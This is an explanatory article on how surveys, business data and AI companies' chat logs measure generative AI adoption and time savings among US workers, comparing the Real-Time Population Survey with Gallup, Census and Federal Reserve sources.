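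The remaining explanations are a real decline in AI use at work or a change in which panel members answered. Overall use hardly changed, and in a poll that Edelman reports for the research group Epoch AI in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, near-daily use rose from 8% to 19% of adults between March and August. A change in who answered therefore seems at least as likely as a real decline, but only the next waves can settle it. In September 2026, using data up to May, Bick and colleagues wrote that adoption "keeps climbing". The claim that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took is still on the tracker's front page, although the tracker's latest figure is below 44%.

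### One limerick a month

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, correctly objected in 2024 that the headline figure counts as a user someone who asked a chatbot for a single limerick in the past month. The yes/no question doesn't distinguish that person from a programmer who works with AI all day, but the follow-up questions make it possible to see how many users use AI that little.

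The survey asks employed people who use generative AI for their job how many days they used it in the previous week. If they answer none, it asks about the previous four weeks. In August 2024, by the revised figures, 28.2% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, including 12.1% who had used it every workday. Only 5.1% said they used it for work but had not done so that week. When use for any purpose is counted, 36.1% of adults had used it in the previous week, and another 8.6% were users who had not.

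Most users had used AI more than once, but many used it infrequently. In November 2024 the economists began to separate people who had used AI on one day from those who had used it on several. That month, 31.0% of workers used it for their job. This included 7.7% of workers who had done so on exactly one day of the previous week and 4.6% who had not done so that week, who together made up 40% of users. By May 2026 the share of workers using it at least weekly had grown to 39.2%, while 45.2% used it at all, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The weekly figure is usually the better one to quote, because all respondents are answering about the same seven days.

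The survey also asks how long people spent "actively using" AI on the days they used it for work. In November 2024, 20.3% of those users chose less than 15 minutes, 42.8% chose 15 to 59 minutes, and 36.9% chose an hour or more, including 8.3% who chose four hours or more. People who used it on more days also used it for longer each day.

Bick and colleagues combine the reported days and minutes of AI use into a share of working time. Because the answers are ranges, each person's share has a lower and an upper bound. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days might report using AI on several days but not all of them, for 15 to 60 minutes on each of those days. The lower bound is then two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3% of the week's working time, and the upper bound is four days of an hour, or 10%. Averaged over all workers, with non-users counted as zero, the bounds for November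 2024 were 1.3% and 5.4% in the working paper and about 1% and 7% in the published version.

The published series gives a single number, the share of work hours in which generative AI is used. According to the FRED Blog, it rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The tracker's figure for August 2026 is 5.3%. Narayanan's objection therefore still partly holds two years later, because around four in ten workers use generative AI for their job, but it is in use for only about one working hour in twenty.

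### From hours saved to productivity

Since November 2024 the survey has also asked people who used AI for work in the previous week how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The options run from less than one hour to more than four. In the first round, a third of users chose an hour or less and a fifth chose four hours or more. The average saving was 5.4% of users' working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, counting the majority who didn't use AI as saving no time, the average was 1.4%.

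To turn this into a productivity estimate, Bick and colleagues use a standard model in which output depends on technology, capital and labor: Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). They treat an hour saved as an extra hour worked and weight each hour by the worker's wage, on the theory that wages reflect the value of an hour's work. AI users earn more than average, so this weighting raises the saving from 1.4% to 2.1%, which in effect gives the economy 2.1% more labor.

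In the model, a 1% increase in labor raises output by 1% times labor's share of costs. The economists use a share of 0.57, which is adjusted for exposure to AI and comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Multiplying 2.1% by 0.57 gives a potential productivity gain of 1.2%. This is a one-time difference in level between an economy with AI and one without it, not 1.2% of extra growth every year. The tracker's 2.1% for August 2026 is a different quantity because it isn't weighted by wages.

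Bick and colleagues check the result against experiments. Weighted by wages, workers spent about 7.0% of their hours using AI, so a gain of 2.1% implies that an hour with AI is 30% more productive than an hour without. Several randomized experiments found an average gain of 27%. The match is encouraging, but the 7.0% is the midpoint between the bounds on hours. If the true share were half as large, the implied gain per hour would be 60%, more than twice the experimental average.

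The calculation holds technology, capital and hours worked fixed, and assumes that any worker's labor can substitute for any other's. Bick and colleagues concede in the working paper that dropping this last assumption would make the gain smaller. The potential gain of 1.2% also depends on workers putting all the time they save into production, which is more doubtful. Someone who finishes a report early may start another or take the rest of the afternoon slowly, especially if the boss doesn't know about the chatbot. Bick and colleagues acknowledge this too, noting that only 5.4% of firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024 and warning that the gains may not appear in productivity statistics for now.

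The estimate also depends on people judging accurately how long last week's work would have taken them without AI, which few have any reason to track. Someone may also use AI to write a memo they would otherwise never have written, then report the hours it would have taken as time saved. Because the lowest option is less than one additional hour, workers who lost time overall because they had to correct a chatbot's mistakes cannot report the loss. If such losses are common, the estimated average time saving is too high.

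## How its results compare with other surveys, company data and chat logs

In late 2025, published estimates of AI adoption in American workplaces ranged from 18% to 78%. Allen (2026) compared three of the surveys that produced these estimates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note. In the RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), 18% of firms used AI. In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, firms that used AI accounted for 78% of employment, and firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, accounted for 54%.

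### Firms, workers and workers' employers

Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts, so different figures can all be correct. For example, ten firms might employ 200 people, with 110 at one firm and ten at each of the others. If the large firm and one small firm use AI, a survey of firms would put adoption at 20% (two of ten). A survey that weights firms by employment would put it at 60%, because 120 of the 200 people work for a firm that uses AI. But if only 66 people at the large firm and four at the small one use AI themselves, a survey of workers would put it at 35% (70 of 200).

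Employment in the real economy is even more concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Both business surveys also find the most AI use in the largest firms.

Firm size can't explain the whole gap between the two business surveys, though. Even without employment weights, 69% of the firms in the Atlanta Fed's sample used AI. Small firms made up 38% of that sample. Even if every larger firm used AI, 20% of the small ones would also have to use it for the total to reach 69%, and that is higher than the BTOS rate for firms of all sizes.

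The questions differ too. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies that includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory with a robot arm can count as using AI. The BTOS asks about the previous two weeks, and until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". A firm that used a chatbot to write its invoices might well have said no. When the Census Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", the rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling.

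Davis et al. point out in *Firm Data on AI* that the people who answer the BTOS are unpaid and typically not executives, so they may not know whether their firm uses AI. Davis helped develop the Atlanta Fed's survey and has a stake in the comparison, but the point is reasonable. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they didn't know. Allen thinks this is too few to be the main cause of the gap, but the figure leaves out people who wrongly believe their firm doesn't use AI, since they would answer no.

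Executives may not know about employees who use chatbots without permission, whereas the RPS asks the employees themselves. Allen also raises the possibility that executives feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, but notes that nobody has shown how much this matters.

Allen concludes that the BTOS is the best source for the share of businesses that use AI, and the RPS for the share of the labor force that uses generative AI at work. He treats the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools through their jobs. That seems right if "access" means tools the employer provides, since workers at firms without AI tools can still use chatbots on their own phones.

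Although the levels differ, the BTOS and the RPS put industries in almost the same order. These are the figures that Allen gives for late 2025:

| Industry | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI (RPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

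This is useful support for the RPS's comparisons between industries, because the Census Bureau surveys businesses and doesn't use an opt-in panel. It doesn't support the overall rate of 41%.

### Surveys that also ask workers

Even surveys of workers, which ought to agree more closely, have disagreed about whether AI use at work is growing. In November 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's online monitor, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, noted that one showed it falling while Gallup and the RPS showed it growing.

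The exception was the survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They questioned 25,146 people in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026 and copied several RPS questions word for word, including "Do you use generative AI for your job?" They describe their sample as a random draw from the survey company Dynata, whose panel consists of volunteers, so the sample isn't a probability sample of the country.

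Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and questions about 23,000 employees aged 18 and over in a typical quarter. It asks how often they use AI in their role, with answers from daily to never, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year as a user, and its question isn't limited to generative AI.

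| Quarter | RPS | Gallup | Hartley and colleagues, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 31.0% | – | 30.1% |
| January–March 2025 | 32.7% | – | 43.2% |
| April–June 2025 | 35.1% | 40% | 45.9% |
| July–September 2025 | 37.4% | 45% | 37% |
| October–December 2025 | 40.7% | 46% | – |
| January–March 2026 | 43.4% | 50% | – |
| April–June 2026 | 45.2% | 52% | – |
| July–September 2026 | 40.5% | 53% | – |

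The first three figures in the last column come from an early version of the paper, quoted in the blog post *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI* (2025). The fourth comes from The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*. With about 4,200 respondents per wave, the standard error of a change is a little over one percentage point, so chance can't explain a nine-point fall.

The July 2026 version puts work use at about 30% at the end of March 2025 and in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year. Most of the jump to 46% is gone, as is most of the fall, although a footnote still mentions a decline in late 2025. New weights may explain the change. Stanford's monitor cites the January 2026 version, so the disagreement it describes is probably smaller than it looks.

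A plateau in the 30s still differs from the RPS estimate, which kept rising until May 2026. One possible cause is that Hartley and colleagues weight their sample much more coarsely than the RPS does. They use two education groups, four age groups and four racial groups, and don't mention occupation. If one wave included fewer office workers, these weights would correct little of the difference.

The Hartley survey also ends for anyone who says they have never heard of generative AI. The same shortcut lowered the RPS figures before August 2025. This and the inclusion of workers over 65 could each explain a lower level of use in the Hartley survey. Neither explains a fall, unless more panel members learned over time that answering "no" ends the survey.

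Hartley and colleagues suggest that interest in AI really did level off, and cite fewer Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". That is weak evidence, because people who use an app every day don't need to search for it. Gallup's surveys offer slightly better support. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* reports that the total share of users was flat in the last quarter of 2025, after growing from 40% to 45% in the summer. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that growth resumed in February 2026, when the share reached 50%. A pause in late 2025 is therefore plausible, but the other surveys show nothing like the nine-point fall first reported.

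Gallup's figures also help interpret the sharp drop in the RPS in August 2026, which Stanford's monitor doesn't take into account. While the RPS rate fell by almost five points, the share using AI in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker rose from 52% to 53%, and the share using it at least a few times a week rose from 30% to 32%. This makes it less likely that AI use really fell and more likely that the mix of people answering the RPS changed.

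The RPS and Gallup agree closely on frequent use. In late 2025, 12% of employees in the Gallup survey used AI every day, and 12% of workers in the RPS had used generative AI every workday of the previous week. Gallup also found that 26% used AI at least a few times a week. In the RPS, 35% had used generative AI at least once in the previous week. A year earlier, 7.7% had used it on only one day. If that share stayed the same, about 27% used it on more than one day in late 2025. Because Gallup recruits at random, its agreement with the RPS is better evidence for the RPS than agreement from other online panels. The comparison isn't exact, since Gallup's question covers all kinds of AI.

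The Federal Reserve's annual household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job in October 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026), about 15 points below the RPS figure for November. That survey also uses a randomly recruited panel. Since two randomly recruited samples gave 25% and 46% in the same quarter, random recruitment alone doesn't establish the true rate. How a survey defines AI and how often someone has to use it to be counted probably matter at least as much.

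### Ten tasks for each job

In August 2025 the RPS began asking people which work tasks they use AI for. The tasks come from O*NET, the US government's database of what each job involves. O*NET lists about 2,000 tasks, far too many to show each respondent.

Bick and colleagues therefore first ask respondents for their occupation. As a respondent types, the survey shows matching titles from a list of more than 40,000. About 40% of workers pick one of these. A coding program offers the others five occupations to choose from, and the analysis excludes those who reject all five, about 4% of all workers. Respondents then see the ten tasks that O*NET rates as most important in their occupation and tick the ones they perform, 4.7 on average. Those who use AI at work also tick the tasks for which they "regularly" use it. A task's adoption rate is the share of people performing it who use AI for it.

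Nearly 14,000 workers answered these questions in the four waves up to May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, over 20% of workers used AI, and in about 16% of occupations, over 70% did. The rates for single tasks were much lower. Fewer than 3% of tasks had a rate above 50%, and the highest was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. So even in occupations where most workers use AI, they use it for different parts of the job.

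The rankings of occupations and tasks are fairly stable across waves. Between the November 2025 wave and each of the other three, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.84 for occupations and 0.73 to 0.76 for tasks. Respondents are evidently not ticking boxes at random, but a constant bias, such as too many technology enthusiasts on the panel, would also produce stable rankings.

Rates for individual tasks and occupations are less reliable, because Bick and colleagues publish any rate based on at least 20 observations. With 20 respondents, a rate of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 82%. Rates of zero are also uncertain. If 14% of people used AI for a task, a sample of 20 would still contain no users about 5% of the time. The ten tasks with no reported AI use include recording service or repair activities,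 which a chatbot could easily help with.

### Predicted and actual use

Before these data existed, researchers often relied on exposure scores, predictions of which work AI could affect. Under the best-known scores, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), a task is exposed if a model like GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity in it. Bick and colleagues found that the three versions of these scores, which assume increasingly capable AI, explain 5%, 40% and 50% of the variation in AI use across occupations, while a score from 2018 explains less than 1%.

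Many of the largest gaps between predicted and actual AI use are in office jobs. The scores imply that 54% of receptionists and 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 8% and 17% did. Bick and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that privacy rules and the consequences of errors discourage people from using AI when they work with sensitive records.

In the other direction, 61% of construction equipment operators reported using AI, against a predicted 20%, as did 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, against a predicted 21%. Bick and colleagues suggest that people with more freedom in how they work find uses that the scores don't capture. Chance and careless answers could also explain these gaps. Among hundreds of noisy estimates, some will be too high by chance, and respondents who say yes to everything inflate the rate most where few people really use AI. The figure for laundry workers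 is hard to rely on without knowing how many of them answered.

Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains 11% of the variation, and the task and worker together explain 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain very little of the difference between workers. Bick and colleagues think experience is part of the reason, since people who already used AI six months earlier now use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Some of the difference may also come from people who tick many boxes on any list.

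### What a share of chats measures

AI companies can study generative AI use without a survey. They use software to match conversations in their chat logs to O*NET tasks. The logs don't depend on users' memory or honesty, but each company's logs cover only its own users and contain no data on people who don't use AI.

They also measure something other than adoption. The number of chats about a task is the product of three things:

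chats = how common the task is × the share of people doing it who use AI for it × the chats each use takes

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers, 400 write reports and 100 write software. A quarter of the report writers use AI for reports and have one chat each, for a total of 100 chats. Half of the programmers use AI for programming and have six chats each, for a total of 300. Programming accounts for 75% of these chats, even though half as many people use AI for it as for reports. Someone who saw only the chat shares could not work out either adoption rate.

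To compare the RPS with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, Bick and colleagues list every case of a worker using AI for a task, calculate each task's share of the total, and group the tasks into 332 categories. These shares don't account for the number of chats per use. The RPS shares have a correlation of 0.11 with OpenAI's data, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. The companies' data also correlate weakly with each other, at 0.08 to 0.38.

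A few very large categories cause most of the disagreement. The table gives the largest category in each source:

| Share of AI use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing texts | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Designing computer systems and software | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Looking up information | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Running an organization's operations | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

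The RPS agrees better with the companies' data on the order of the categories than on their size, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.57. But the companies' data agree even more closely with each other, at 0.62 to 0.69.

### Who is right about editing

Bick and colleagues blame the classifiers, the software that sorts chats by task. O*NET describes most tasks by their purpose within a job. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyze data, the matching O*NET task is researching a topic in their area of expertise. But the chat usually doesn't reveal the user's job, so the classifier picks a task called "analyze data", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Similarly, any request to improve a text can be classified as "edit written materials", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations with that task in O*NET.

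This explains the 15.1% well, but the RPS figure of 0.1% is tiny largely because of the survey's design. Respondents can tick only the ten tasks on their screen, so a lawyer or a nurse who uses AI mainly to polish emails can't report it if editing isn't among them. When people can answer more freely, writing ranks near the top. In Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026, 51% of those who used AI at work used it for writing and editing, more than for anything else. Writing also ranked first in earlier waves of the RPS, which asked about basic activities.

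OpenAI's figure more accurately describes what people do with chatbots. The RPS figure is better for studying which occupations' listed tasks involve AI. Bick and colleagues partly accept this, and suggest that researchers sort chats by basic activities instead of O*NET tasks.

They also defend the limit of ten by showing that the tasks on screen have roughly the same distribution as all the tasks O*NET assigns to American workers (a correlation of 0.88). But that benchmark also comes from O*NET, so it can't reveal work that O*NET leaves out or combines with another task.

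Confusion between similar tasks cannot be the whole explanation either, because much of the disagreement remains when Bick and colleagues merge the 332 categories into nine broad ones. The correlation with the RPS rises to 0.58 for OpenAI and 0.56 for Anthropic, but is only 0.20 for Microsoft. With nine categories, the OpenAI and Anthropic data correlate with each other at 0.94. Differences between each company's users and the workforce probably account for some of the rest. For example, the OpenAI and Anthropic data leave out employer accounts. The Anthropic data also date from March 2025, before the RPS had asked about tasks.

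The choice of measure can change conclusions about jobs. Hartley and colleagues tested whether job postings had fallen more in occupations where they expected more AI use. When they predicted use from the Eloundou scores, a ten-point higher rate was associated with 2.7% fewer postings, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. With a score that Anthropic built largely from observed AI use, the decline was 11% and statistically significant. They trust the first result more because firms that are already cutting costs may push their workers to use AI. Bick and colleagues object to scores built from chats for a different reason, that misclassified chats credit AI use to the wrong occupations. They propose using RPS adoption rates instead. Those rates avoid those errors, but they also measure actual use, so Hartley and colleagues' objection still applies.
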